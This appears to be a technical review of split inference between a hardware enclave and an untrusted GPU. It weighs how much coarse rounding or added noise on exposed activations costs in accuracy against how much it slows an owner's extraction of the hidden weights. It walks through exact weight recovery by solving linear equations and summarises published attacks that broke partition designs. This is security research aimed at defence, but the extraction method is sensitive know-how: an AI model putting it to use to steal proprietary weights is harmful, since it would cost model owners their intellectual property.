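# Quantizing or perturbing exposed activations: accuracy cost against resistance to weight extraction

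## The exposed activations and what an attacker wants from them

A neural network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply a list of numbers by a table of stored values, called weights, and pass the result on. Training sets the weights, often at great expense, and anyone who has them can run the network without its maker. Makers still have reasons to run their networks on machines that other people control, and split inference is one way to do so. A small part of the network runs inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. The rest runs on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), whose memory the owner can read.

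The enclave and the GPU have to exchange intermediate results. These depend on the hidden weights, and in the simplest case a few thousand results are enough to compute the weights exactly. One proposed defense is to round the results coarsely or add random noise to them before they leave the enclave. This makes the network less accurate, because the GPU computes with the distorted numbers. Few people have directly measured how much protection a given loss of accuracy provides.

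### Why a network ends up on someone else's machine

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons for running large language models outside the provider's data centre. Companies want to process confidential data on their own premises, cars and robots cannot wait for a remote server, and phones now have chips fast enough to run a model locally. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 peer-reviewed works, adds that running models locally saves bandwidth. It also finds that about half of the defence papers concern theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the move to cost, because cloud bills grow with demand and the user's own device is cheap to use.

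Running the whole network inside an enclave would avoid exposing activations, but enclaves are slow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown at up to 50 times. In their own test on a desktop machine, the image classifier VGG16 ran about 66 times slower entirely inside an Intel SGX enclave than entirely on the GPU. An enclave on a general-purpose processor lacks a GPU's throughput in matrix multiplication, as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains, and it also loses time moving data in and out of protected memory.

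Most designs split the work because the alternatives have drawbacks. Some recent GPUs can themselves act as enclaves, but Saini and colleagues describe their availability as limited. *TZ-LLM* (2025) keeps a phone's language model inside Arm's TrustZone enclave and brings the phone's neural accelerator in with it, so the maker must trust the accelerator and its driver too. Cryptography alone could in principle scramble a program so that it runs without revealing its contents. But *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that, for a function that only computes the logical AND of 32 bits, scrambling takes 23.5 minutes and evaluating the result takes 77 seconds.

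### What crosses the boundary

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer passes to the next layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). Activations pass between the enclave and the untrusted hardware at the partition boundary. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five families. The designer's choice of which part of the network to hide directly affects the traffic across the boundary and what an onlooker learns from it.

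| What the enclave holds | What enters the enclave | What leaves it for the GPU or the user |
|---|---|---|
| The last layers | The activation from the last GPU layer | Only the final answer |
| The first layers | The user's input | The activation after the last shielded layer |
| Layers in the middle | The activation from the GPU layer before | The activation for the GPU layer after |
| Secret keys, while the GPU holds scrambled weights | The product that the GPU computed | A disguised activation for the GPU to multiply |

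Distortion is a defence for the second and third rows, where the enclave computes with secret weights and then has to release the result so that the GPU can continue. A designer who hides only the last layers releases no intermediate value. Designers of scrambled-weight systems mostly rely on a mask, which is secret noise that the enclave adds to the data. The enclave later subtracts the mask's effect, so the mask causes no error in the final result, whereas a distortion is never removed.

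The enclave does not have to be in the same device as the GPU. In the design of Refael and colleagues, the trusted side is a cloud server, and each layer's weight matrix W is split into a sum of two matrices. The server keeps the small part that carries most of the layer's effect, and the device gets the remainder. Jain and colleagues describe a naive way to run such a layer to show its flaw. The server sends the layer's input to the device, which multiplies it by its share of W and returns the product. The server adds the product from its own share, applies the layer's non-linear function and sends the result to the device as the input to the next layer. After each round, the device has the complete input and output of a layer whose weights it was never supposed to learn.

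### What the device owner can record and feed in

Most of this literature assumes a strong attacker, which seems right for someone who has the device in hand. Refael and colleagues grant the attacker indefinite physical access, full administrator rights and unlimited queries to the secure side. Saini and colleagues let the attacker observe, intercept and modify everything that passes between the enclave and the GPU. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder attacker who follows the protocol but records every tensor (array of numbers) that passes between the two, and who also has the public model that the maker started from. All three leave out attacks on the enclave itself, such as reading its secrets from power consumption or timing.

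For each token the network processes, the owner can record one observation, which pairs a shielded layer's input with its exposed output. A device that generates 20 tokens a second produces about 1.7 million observations in a day. The owner can also choose at least the text or image that goes into the network, and the threat model of *Amulet* (2025) explicitly allows arbitrary inputs. If the GPU supplies the enclave's input and the enclave does not check it, the owner can replace the activation with any vector.

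Some proposals assume a weaker attacker. *SecureInfer* (2025), which lists perturbation of outputs among its protections, assumes one with user-level access who collects final outputs and queries the system repeatedly. A defence that holds against that attacker may fail against one who reads the GPU's memory. *SpliTEE* (2026), another split system, protects the user's prompt rather than the weights. The service provider owns the GPU, and the weights are safe because the user receives only the finished text. In *Model Rake* (2025), the attacker is a server that receives intermediate values from its clients during joint training and uses them to copy the clients' layers.

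### Clean activations determine a linear layer

Take a shielded layer that computes y = Wx, where x is a vector of d numbers, y a vector of m numbers and W a table of m × d weights. The attacker knows x and y for each observation. One observation supplies m equations, one for each output, and each row of W has d unknowns. With d observations whose inputs are linearly independent (no input is a weighted sum of the others), the equations have exactly one solution. Written in matrices, the attacker lines up the inputs as the columns of a square matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and

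W = Y X⁻¹.

A case with two inputs and two outputs shows the whole procedure. Let the hidden weights be

W = [ 2  −1 ; 0.6  3 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The attacker sends in x₁ = (1, 1) and sees y₁ = (1, 3.6). Then they send in x₂ = (1, −1) and see y₂ = (3, −2.4). The sum of the two inputs is (2, 0), so the sum of the outputs, (4, 1.2), is twice the first column of W, and that column is (2, 0.6). The difference of the inputs is (0, 2), so the difference of the outputs, (−2, 6), is twice the second column, which is (−1, 3). The attacker has all four weights. A third input, say (3, 2), works as a check: the recovered table predicts (4, 7.8), and the enclave returns exactly that.

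The same method works on larger layers. To recover a layer with 4,096 inputs, an ordinary width for a language model, an attacker needs 4,096 independent observations, which one long document can supply. Solving the equations takes on the order of 4,096³ ≈ 69 billion arithmetic operations, or seconds on a laptop. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the attacker needs one more observation.

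*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this method on logistic regression, a one-layer classifier whose confidence score the attacker can convert back into a weighted sum of the inputs. With d inputs, d + 1 random queries suffice. Extracting a model that the team had trained on Amazon's prediction service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The partition boundary gives the attacker access to the middle of a deep network, where they can extract layers one at a time with far fewer queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that equation-solving attacks on a model's final outputs need one to four queries per parameter. A square layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, but 4,096 observations at the boundary cover them all, since each observation gives 4,096 outputs.

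Two complications can make extraction harder, but neither gives the defender much protection. First, the enclave may apply a non-linear function before it releases the result. If the function is invertible, the attacker inverts it first, as Jain and colleagues point out. If it is the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the positive outputs still give equations, but the zeros give only inequalities. With about half the outputs positive, the attacker needs roughly twice as many observations. Second, natural inputs may not be independent, because the activations that real text produces can crowd into a few directions. The attacker then learns only what W does in those directions. This hardly matters for running the model, because ordinary text never uses the other directions, and an attacker who can write their own activations into the enclave's input can learn what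 W does there too.

The argument does require linearity. If the enclave holds several layers with non-linear functions between them and releases only the last result, no single matrix relates input to output. The attacker must then train a new network to imitate the block, which is called distillation.

### Rounding and noise

Quantization rounds each value to one of 2^b fixed levels, where b is the number of bits, so 8 bits give 256 levels and 2 bits give four. If the levels are a distance Δ apart, rounding moves any value within their range by at most Δ/2. A given value always rounds to the same level, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. In the example above, rounding to whole numbers turns y₁ into (1, 4) and y₂ into (3, −2). The same sums and differences now give the weights 2, −1, 1 and 3, which are all correct except the 1, which should be 0.6.

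With additive noise, the enclave adds a random number to each value before releasing it. The numbers are drawn afresh each time, so the same input produces different outputs. Suppose the noise turns y₁ into (1.3, 3.4) and y₂ into (2.9, −2.0). The attacker then computes weights of 2.1, −0.8, 0.7 and 2.7, all slightly off. They can collect more than two observations and find the matrix that best fits them all, and the central calculation for noise is how fast this shrinks the error.

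The distortion ratio r puts quantization and perturbation on one scale. It is the variance of the distortion divided by the variance of the undistorted activation, so it is 0 when the activations are released unchanged and 1 when the two variances are equal.

### Grades of success

An attacker who recovers a weight of 2 as 2.1 has not stolen the exact weight, but may not care. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four attacker goals, from hardest to easiest.

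Exact extraction, which recovers every weight, is impossible for many networks, including those built on ReLU, if the attacker sees only the model's inputs and final outputs. Different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a ReLU network behaves the same if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 5 and its outgoing weights are divided by 5, or if the neurons within a layer are reordered along with their weights. A partition boundary removes much of this ambiguity. An attacker who sees both the input and the output of a shielded linear layer also sees the order and scale of the neurons on either side, so the layer's weight matrix W has only one possible value. The ambiguity remains for layers that sit between other layers inside the enclave.

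Functionally equivalent extraction yields a model that gives the same output as the victim on every possible input, even if its weights differ. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the worst case is impractical by constructing two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴ queries. But the proof assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that functionally equivalent extraction becomes practical when this assumption fails, and cite an attack that measured a chip's power consumption. Exposed activations also break the assumption, and are more convenient for the attacker than power measurements.

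Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate (the attacker's copy) gives the same answer as the victim, including when the victim is wrong. It is a looser goal because it covers only the inputs the attacker cares about, but training a copy rarely achieves it completely. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best fidelity was 93.4%, even though the attacker had the victim's training data and training settings.

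Task accuracy measures only how well the surrogate does the job, and it can differ considerably from fidelity. If the victim answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the surrogate also answers 90 correctly but fails on ten different ones, their task accuracy is identical but the surrogate's fidelity is 80%.

Which of these a defender should worry about depends on what the model is for. A company that sells access to a language model loses business to any copy that does the job equally well, even one that makes different mistakes, so its concern is task accuracy. Someone who runs a spam or malware filter has more to fear from fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues describe how an attacker can use extraction for evasion, by looking for messages that get past the copy and sending them to the original. This works only if the two models make the same mistakes. Fidelity also matters to a hospital or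 bank that trained on private records, because an attacker can use the copy to test whether a given record was in the training set. Exact weights matter most to a maker whose secret is a modest change to a public model, because an attacker can subtract the public weights from the recovered ones to isolate that change. *SecureInfer* lists such fine-tuned additions among the assets to protect.

Distortion hinders some of these goals more than others. A little noise prevents exact recovery, as the small example showed, but weights that are all slightly wrong may still make a serviceable model. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy comes within a set tolerance of the victim's. Measuring only how far the recovered weights are from the true ones tests a defence against exact recovery, which most attackers don't need.

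### The black-box floor

Even if the boundary defence were perfect and the attacker learned nothing from the traffic, they could still query the model, collect its answers and train a surrogate on them. The quality the surrogate reaches this way is the black-box floor. No boundary defence can push the surrogate below it, because the device has to return answers to be useful. Refael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, noting that extraction through the ordinary interface can compromise a model at any level of hardware security.

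Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately an attacker could copy an image classifier by seeing only its predicted labels, with fewer queries than 1% of the training set. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the copy reached 19.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. With the whole model exposed on the GPU, the attacker reached 95.9%. Attacks on five published partition designs reached 87.6% to 93.9%, so the designs gave little protection. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset, attacks on these designs were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as the label-only baseline. *TEESlice* (2024), a later version of the same work, reports 4.57 times for the fully exposed model. These attacks used the weights left on the GPU and the model's labels. They did not fit anything to the boundary traffic, which would have given the attacker more information.

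*TensorShield* (2025) uses the same standard, the attack accuracy that remains when the enclave shields the entire model. Jain and colleagues define the formal version, in which a protocol is secure if a simulator, given only the model's input, its final output and the openly exposed weights, can produce a fake record of the traffic that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The real record then gives the attacker nothing they could not have computed without it. A protocol that exposes distorted activations will generally not meet this definition, because the activations have to keep some of their true value for the GPU to use, but distortion can slow the leak.

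The floor also rises with the number of queries and with how much each answer contains. Attacks by Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries against models that return only a label as against models that return confidence scores, but they still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of simple model. If a model is easy to copy from its answers, protecting the activations at the boundary may gain little.

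### The adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Refael and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the protocol and its settings, as cryptographers do when they analyse a cipher. When the defence distorts activations, such an attacker knows the number of bits or the variance of the noise, knows which layers the enclave holds, and chooses inputs and a fitting procedure accordingly.

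Several partition designs have failed against later attacks. DarkneTZ and Magnitude, two of the five designs that Zhang and colleagues tested, had held up in their original experiments, where the attacker started from nothing. The protection mostly vanished when Zhang and colleagues let the attacker start from a public pretrained model. They also recovered 95% of the scrambled weights from ShadowNet, a design that scrambles the weights on the GPU. Saini and colleagues later broke systems that reuse a small stock of precomputed noise, recovering the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. ArrowCloak, a scrambling scheme from 2025, lasted about a year before *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* and Zhou and colleagues both reported attacks on it. Zhou and colleagues then propose a stronger scheme, but they state that they tested it only against their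 existing attack, not one built for the new defence. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the scheme will last, and the same is true of any claim for rounding or noise that has not been tested against an attack designed for it.

### Two curves

The defender has to weigh two quantities that both depend on the distortion ratio r. The first is the accuracy the honest user gets, which starts at the undistorted model's accuracy and falls as r grows. The second is the attacker's effort, most naturally measured as the number of observations needed to bring a surrogate to a stated quality, which could be weights within some error, a given fidelity, or an accuracy within a few points of the victim's. For a linear layer of width d, this number starts at d and rises with r. It stops mattering once the boundary route takes more effort than copying the model from its answers.

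The defender wants a value of r at which the first curve has barely dropped and the second is already beyond the attacker's means. Zhang and colleagues posed the corresponding problem for partitioning, where the aim is to minimise the share of the computation that runs inside the enclave while keeping the attack's success within a small margin of the floor. Their defence did not reduce accuracy, but they found no setting that carried over from one case to the next. Protecting the classifier AlexNet by hiding its last layers meant running 39% of the computation in the enclave for one dataset and all of it for another. Distortion lowers accuracy instead of adding enclave computation, and there is no reason to expect its curves to be more uniform across models until they have been measured.

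How much resistance a defence needs depends on how many observations the attacker can collect. Raising the number needed to extract the weights from four thousand to four million might be enough to protect a cloud service that charges per query and limits the query rate. But someone who owns the device running the model can collect four million in a little over two days at 20 tokens a second.

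## What distortion costs in task accuracy

Measuring how distortion affects accuracy doesn't require an attacker. A defender can distort the activations, run the network and count the wrong answers. Most such measurements come from engineers who compress networks to save memory or bandwidth. These engineers try to keep the error in the activations small while using few bits, whereas a defender needs that error to be large and hopes it does little harm to accuracy.

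### The size of a rounding error

A uniform quantizer divides the range from −A to A into 2^b cells of equal width Δ = 2A/2^b and replaces each value with the centre of its cell. The error e then lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the cells are narrow compared with the spread of the activations, every error in that interval is about equally likely, and its variance is the average of e² over the interval:

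(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12.

Dividing by the variance σ² of the activations gives the distortion ratio. If the range reaches k standard deviations on either side, so that A = kσ, then

r = Δ²/(12σ²) = k²/(3 · 4^b).

One more bit halves Δ and divides r by four. Engineers usually report the inverse of r as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is −10 log₁₀ r, and on that scale each bit adds about 6 dB. With a range of four standard deviations, the formula gives these values:

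| Bits | Levels | Distortion ratio r | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.00008 | 41 dB |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0013 | 29 dB |
| 4 | 16 | 0.021 | 17 dB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 5 dB |

A value outside the range gets the outermost level, which is called clipping. Widening the range reduces clipping but makes every cell wider. If the activations follow a bell curve, narrowing the range from four standard deviations to two clips about 5% of the values. At 2 bits this still cuts r from about 0.33 to 0.12. At 8 bits it would raise r more than a hundredfold, because the rounding error was already tiny and the clipping error now dominates.

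### A few enormous activations

Activations in language models do not follow a bell curve. *RAMP* (2026) reports that activations in the attention output layers of Llama-2-7B reach 127.3, while their median magnitude is about 1.3. *RAMP* sets the quantizer's step to the largest magnitude divided by 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits. At 4 bits the step is 8.5, so any activation with a magnitude below 4.2 rounds to zero.

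A made-up vector with these proportions shows why neither choice of range works. It has 4,095 values from a bell curve with a median magnitude of 1.3, plus a single value of 127.3 that accounts for slightly more than half of the vector's sum of squares. If the designer widens the 4-bit range to include the large value, about 97% of the ordinary values round to zero, and r is 0.44. If the designer clips at four standard deviations of the ordinary values, these keep their precision, but the large value loses 94% of its size, and r is 0.47. The two ratios are nearly equal even though clipping badly distorts only one value.

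Networks need both large and small activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which sufficiently large models ran at 8 bits without loss only if the quantizer preserved the rare large features. *RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a compression system for language models split between a user's device and the cloud. In one baseline, the sender kept only the largest activations, which halved the traffic, and the accuracy of GLM-4-9B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 80.6% to 64.2%.

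*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) distinguishes systematic outliers, which are large values that occur in a few channels (positions in the activation vector) for every token, from massive outliers, which are much larger but occur only for particular tokens. The massive outliers exceeded 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers, so a partition boundary beside one of those layers would be a bad place for coarse rounding. In the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that *OCGQuant* (2026) examined, the three largest activations were far above the median in most layers and stayed in the same few channels across tokens. Qwen3 had the most extreme values. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that normalization, which rescales a layer's input to a standard size, reduces massive activations but leaves them large enough to cause significant quantization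 error.

As a result, the table above is too optimistic for a language model. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) measured signal-to-noise ratios below 10 dB in nearly all layers of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit integers, and only 5 dB in some. These ratios correspond to an r of 0.1 to 0.3, while the bell-curve formula gives 0.02.

Outliers also make r unreliable for comparing models. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the activation error caused by rounding the weights of several models, then tested whether the setting with the better signal-to-noise ratio also kept more of its task performance. This held in 98.3% of comparisons between settings that differed only in bit width. Between models of different sizes, it held in only 47.7% of comparisons when the ratio was pooled over all layers and channels, which is about chance,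 but in almost 90% when the median channel's ratio was used. A defender can therefore use r to compare settings for one model, but an r that is safe for one model may ruin another's accuracy.

Engineers can handle the outliers by sending the largest values separately at high precision, or by giving each token its own scale, as is usual in the 4-bit systems that *PLoQ* (2026) describes. They can also rotate the vector first, as in the 2024 method QuaRot, so that each large value spreads over all the coordinates. In the made-up vector, a rotation turns the 127.3 into a contribution of about 2 to every coordinate, and 4 bits then give an r of about 0.02 instead of 0.44. All of these methods preserve accuracy by making the error smaller, so a defender who adopts one also gives the attacker more accurate activations.

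### What later layers do to an error

Let h be the activation at the boundary, e the distortion and z the network's final scores, one for each possible answer. For a small error,

z(h + e) ≈ z(h) + J e,

where J is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes with the j-th activation. J is the product of the corresponding tables for all the later layers, so each layer in turn shrinks, stretches or redirects the error. An error in a direction that J maps to nearly zero costs nothing, however large it is.

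Normalization divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, and some versions subtract the mean first. This removes any error that scales the whole vector by a constant. Independent noise with ratio r increases the vector's size, so normalization divides the true signal by an extra factor of √(1 + r), which shrinks it by about 13% for r = 0.33. Clipping one large value can also distort the others at this step. In the made-up vector, clipping the 127.3 reduces the root-mean-square size from 2.77 to 1.93, so normalization would then make the other 4,095 values 43% too large.

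A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so the next activation is h + f(h). An error in h therefore passes through the block unchanged, and the block's own response to the error is added to it. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that if a block changes its output f(h) by at most K times any change in h, the error grows by at most a factor of 1 + K in that block. Over 30 blocks, this worst-case bound allows the error to grow by a factor of about 17 with K = 0.1 and about 190,000 with K = 0.5, so it is too loose to be much use for choosing how much distortion to apply.

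Measured growth is much milder. Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe the relative error R that enters block l with the recurrence

R(l+1) ≈ G(l) · R(l) + Q(l),

where Q is the error that the block adds and G is the factor by which it multiplies the error it received. To measure G they fed the distorted activation through the undistorted block, which is also what happens after a partition boundary. In the middle layers of the larger Qwen3 models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, G was mostly close to 1 or slightly below it. The small models amplified errors over many successive layers. Even a modest difference compounds: over 30 blocks, a gain of 0.98 reduces r by almost half, and a gain of 1.05 makes it more than four times as large.

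Some non-linear functions flatten out at one or both ends, where they suppress errors. With ReLU, an error in a negative value disappears unless it pushes the value above zero. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, is nearly flat when one token dominates. With two tokens and a weight of 0.99 on one of them, a small change in the scores changes the weights about 25 times less than when the two are tied.

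### When an answer changes

A classifier gives the answer with the highest score, and a language model in its simplest mode picks the next token the same way. The decision margin m is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If g is the winner's row of J minus the runner-up's, the distortion changes the margin by about g · e, and the answer changes only if g · e is below −m. If each activation has an independent error with standard deviation s, the probability of a change is about Φ(−m/(s‖g‖)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

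A network with two exposed activations and two possible answers is enough to see all of this at work. Let h = (1.8, −0.9), and let the scores be

A = h₁ − h₂ = 2.7 and B = 2.2 + 3 · max(0, h₂) = 2.2.

The network answers A with a margin of 0.5. A 4-bit quantizer with a range from −4 to 4 has cells of width 0.5 and releases (1.75, −0.75). A's score falls to 2.5 and B's stays at 2.2, so the answer is still A. A 2-bit quantizer with the same range has cells of width 2 and releases (1, −1). A's score falls to 2.0, below B's 2.2, so the network wrongly answers B. In both cases h₂ stays negative, so its error doesn't affect B's score, despite the factor of 3.

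Quantization gives a single outcome, but random noise with the same variance changes the answer with some probability. Near this h, the margin changes by e₁ − e₂, so ‖g‖ = √2. Noise matched to the 4-bit error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√12 = 0.144 and changes the answer in about 0.7% of runs. Noise matched to the 2-bit error has a standard deviation of 0.577 and changes the answer in about 27% of runs.

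Questions in a test set have different margins, and the answers to those with small margins flip first. This is why accuracy usually stays flat for a while as distortion increases, then drops steeply. Some flips also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so mild distortion can leave accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly by chance.

Distortion harms long answers more than short ones, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a distortion had a 0.5% chance of causing a mistake that ruins the answer at each token, a 200-token answer would avoid such a mistake only 37% of the time, whereas a multiple-choice question that the model answers in one step would hardly be affected.

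### Errors from several boundaries

A design that shields several separate layers releases several distorted activations in one pass through the network. Later blocks scale each error, and if the errors are independent, their scaled variances add. If four boundaries each disturb the margin in the small example as much as the first one did, the standard deviation of the disturbance doubles, and at 4 bits the chance of a changed answer rises from 0.7% to 11%.

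If the gains are all close to 1, a defender with n boundaries must divide r by n at each one to keep the same total error. That takes ½ log₂ n extra bits per activation, or 2.5 bits for 32 boundaries. A model that tolerates 4 bits at one boundary may need 6 or 7 if every layer has a boundary.

Four equal errors in the same direction add up to four times the size of one, rather than the roughly twofold total expected if they were independent. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) warns that the distorted scales caused by outliers produce systematic errors of this kind, which accumulate with depth. However, *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that the error a block adds tends to point against the error already present, so the two partly cancel. Adding the variances is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the total error, but it could be too low or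 too high.

### Measured losses at one or two boundaries

The published experiments closest to distorting activations at a partition boundary come from split computing, where a device runs a network's first layers and a server runs the rest. Sung, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Range Asymmetric Numeral Systems-Based Lightweight Intermediate Feature Compression for Split Computing*, rounded the activations at a single split point, with a range set by the smallest and largest values, and did not retrain the models. They tested two image classifiers, and two sizes of Llama-2 on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues kept the first and last layers on the user's device and the middle layers in the cloud, so activations crossed two boundaries. Their baselines rounded all the activations in a transfer with a single scale.

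Accuracy in percent was as follows, with the Llama-2 rows averaged over the seven benchmarks. A dash marks a missing measurement.

| Model and task | Boundaries | Undistorted | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 images | 1 | – | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.3 | Sung and colleagues |
| ResNet50, ImageNet images | 1 | – | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 68.1 | Sung and colleagues |
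| Llama-2-7B, seven benchmarks | 1 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 51.6 | Sung and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B, seven benchmarks | 1 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 47.9 | Sung and colleagues |
| GLM-4-9B, GSM8K maths | 2 | 80.6 | 80.9 | – | 1.8 | – | Yang, Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K maths | 2 | 86.1 | 84.4 | – | 0.7 | – | Yang, Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K maths | 2 | 91.9 | 80.4 | – | 1.9 | – | Yang, Zhao and colleagues |

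The image classifiers lose almost no accuracy down to 4 bits and five or six points at 2 bits. Sung and colleagues tested five other image networks at 4 bits, and each stayed within 0.2 points of its undistorted accuracy. Accuracy depends somewhat on where the network is split. At 3 bits, it varied across four split locations by 2.5 points in one of the two ResNets and by less than one point in the other.

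The Llama-2 averages combine very different losses across tasks. At 4 bits, the 7B model lost 19.8 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but an average of only 2 points on the other six benchmarks. It did better on BoolQ at 2 bits than at 4, which suggests that its answers had become nearly arbitrary. On Winogrande, where guessing is right half the time, the undistorted 7B model scored 50.4%, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. It scored only 59.6% on PIQA, another two-way choice, although a different evaluation recorded 76% for the same model with 4-bit activations. The loss on a well-configured Llama-2 could therefore be larger than these averages.

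The results of Yang, Zhao and colleagues are much worse. All three models were useless at 4 bits, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 11.5 points on GSM8K even at 8 bits. Answer length explains part of the difference, since the same 70B model at 8 bits lost only 1.9 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but 17.8 points on the harder maths problems of MATH-500. It can't explain all of it, because on HellaSwag at 4 bits GLM-4-9B fell from 80.2% to 45.7%, while the Llama-2-7B of Sung and colleagues lost nothing and their 13B model lost 13.3 points. The second boundary, the choice of split points and larger outliers in newer models could all contribute, but neither group ran an experiment to separate them.

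Yang, Zhao and colleagues' own method also sent mostly 4-bit values, but it changed none of the twelve accuracy scores by more than 2.5 points and lowered none by more than 0.4. The sender subtracts a prediction that both sides can compute and rounds only the remainder, which has a narrow enough range for 4 bits to describe it finely. The sender can also transmit the prompt's largest remainders at higher precision. The receiver then rebuilds nearly the original activation, and if the receiver is the untrusted GPU, its owner gets those values too. How much a 4-bit boundary reduces accuracy, and how much it hides from an attacker, therefore depends heavily on the quantizer.

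### Rounding at one boundary and at every layer

Most research on low-bit activations distorts them at every layer so that the whole network can run on low-precision arithmetic. This should reduce accuracy more than distorting them at a single boundary, and *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (Sung and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Its method splits Llama-2 after layer 20, sends values above a threshold separately and rounds the rest. The competing method, Atom, rounds activations at every layer. All the models have 4-bit weights.

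Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the 7B model scored 63.9% with 4-bit rounding only at the split and 61.9% with 3-bit rounding there, a drop of 2.0 points. With Atom, it scored 61.2% at 4 bits and 53.0% at 3 bits, a drop of 8.2 points. For the 13B model, the drops were nearly equal, at 8.4 points with rounding only at the split and 8.7 points with Atom. The two methods also treat large values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of distorted layers.

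Much of the work on fully quantized networks measures perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *APEX4* (2026) describes a system with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations in every layer. Its perplexity was 6.09 on Llama-3-8B, and it was between 0.20 and 1.06 points higher than that of two systems with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Weights seem to tolerate low precision better than activations. When *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) varied both between 3 and 8 bits in Llama-2-7B, extra bits for activations reduced perplexity more than extra bits for weights.

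Larger models tolerate rounding better in most of this work. *APEX4* reports that 4-bit weights and activations raised perplexity by 0.97 for Llama-2 7B, 0.71 for 13B and 0.63 for 70B. Sung and colleagues found the opposite at a single boundary, where the 13B model lost three times as much as the 7B model at 2 bits, so a defender can't assume a small model's result is a safe estimate for a large one.

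The direction of an error also affects accuracy. *ResCom* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a small correction to the attention layers of a Llama-3-8B model with 4-bit weights and activations. The correction was limited to 32 directions per layer, out of 4,096. It lowered perplexity from 7.708 to 7.147 (about 7%) and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.0% to 36.2%, so removing the error in a few well-chosen directions can help considerably. A defender could in principle use this by putting the distortion where it doesn't affect the later layers. The correction itself is no use at an enclave boundary, because it is computed from the remainder that rounding discards, and releasing that remainder would reveal part of what the enclave had hidden.

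### Random noise

There are far fewer measurements for noise than for rounding. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to a language model's hidden states (its internal activations) to get varied lines of reasoning from the same question. To choose how much noise to add, the experimenters varied its length from 0 to 50 times that of the activation. As the noise grew, accuracy in every model tested stayed fairly flat, then dropped steeply and levelled off near random guessing. With noise a fifth as long as the activation, accuracy was within 2–5% of the undisturbed model's.

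The distortion ratio is the square of that fraction, so a fifth corresponds to r = 0.04. The bell-curve formula gives the same error for a quantizer with a range of four standard deviations at about 3.5 bits. This fits the rounding results reasonably well, since careful quantizers start to lose accuracy at around 4 bits and lose a lot at 3. Outliers complicate the comparison here too. In the made-up vector, where one value holds half the sum of squares, noise with r = 0.04 overall is 0.08 of the variance of the ordinary values. The noise in *NoisyCoconut* was also used to vary a model's reasoning, so noise at a partition boundary could well affect accuracy differently, particularly if every token of a long answer receives fresh noise.

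### Networks trained to tolerate distortion

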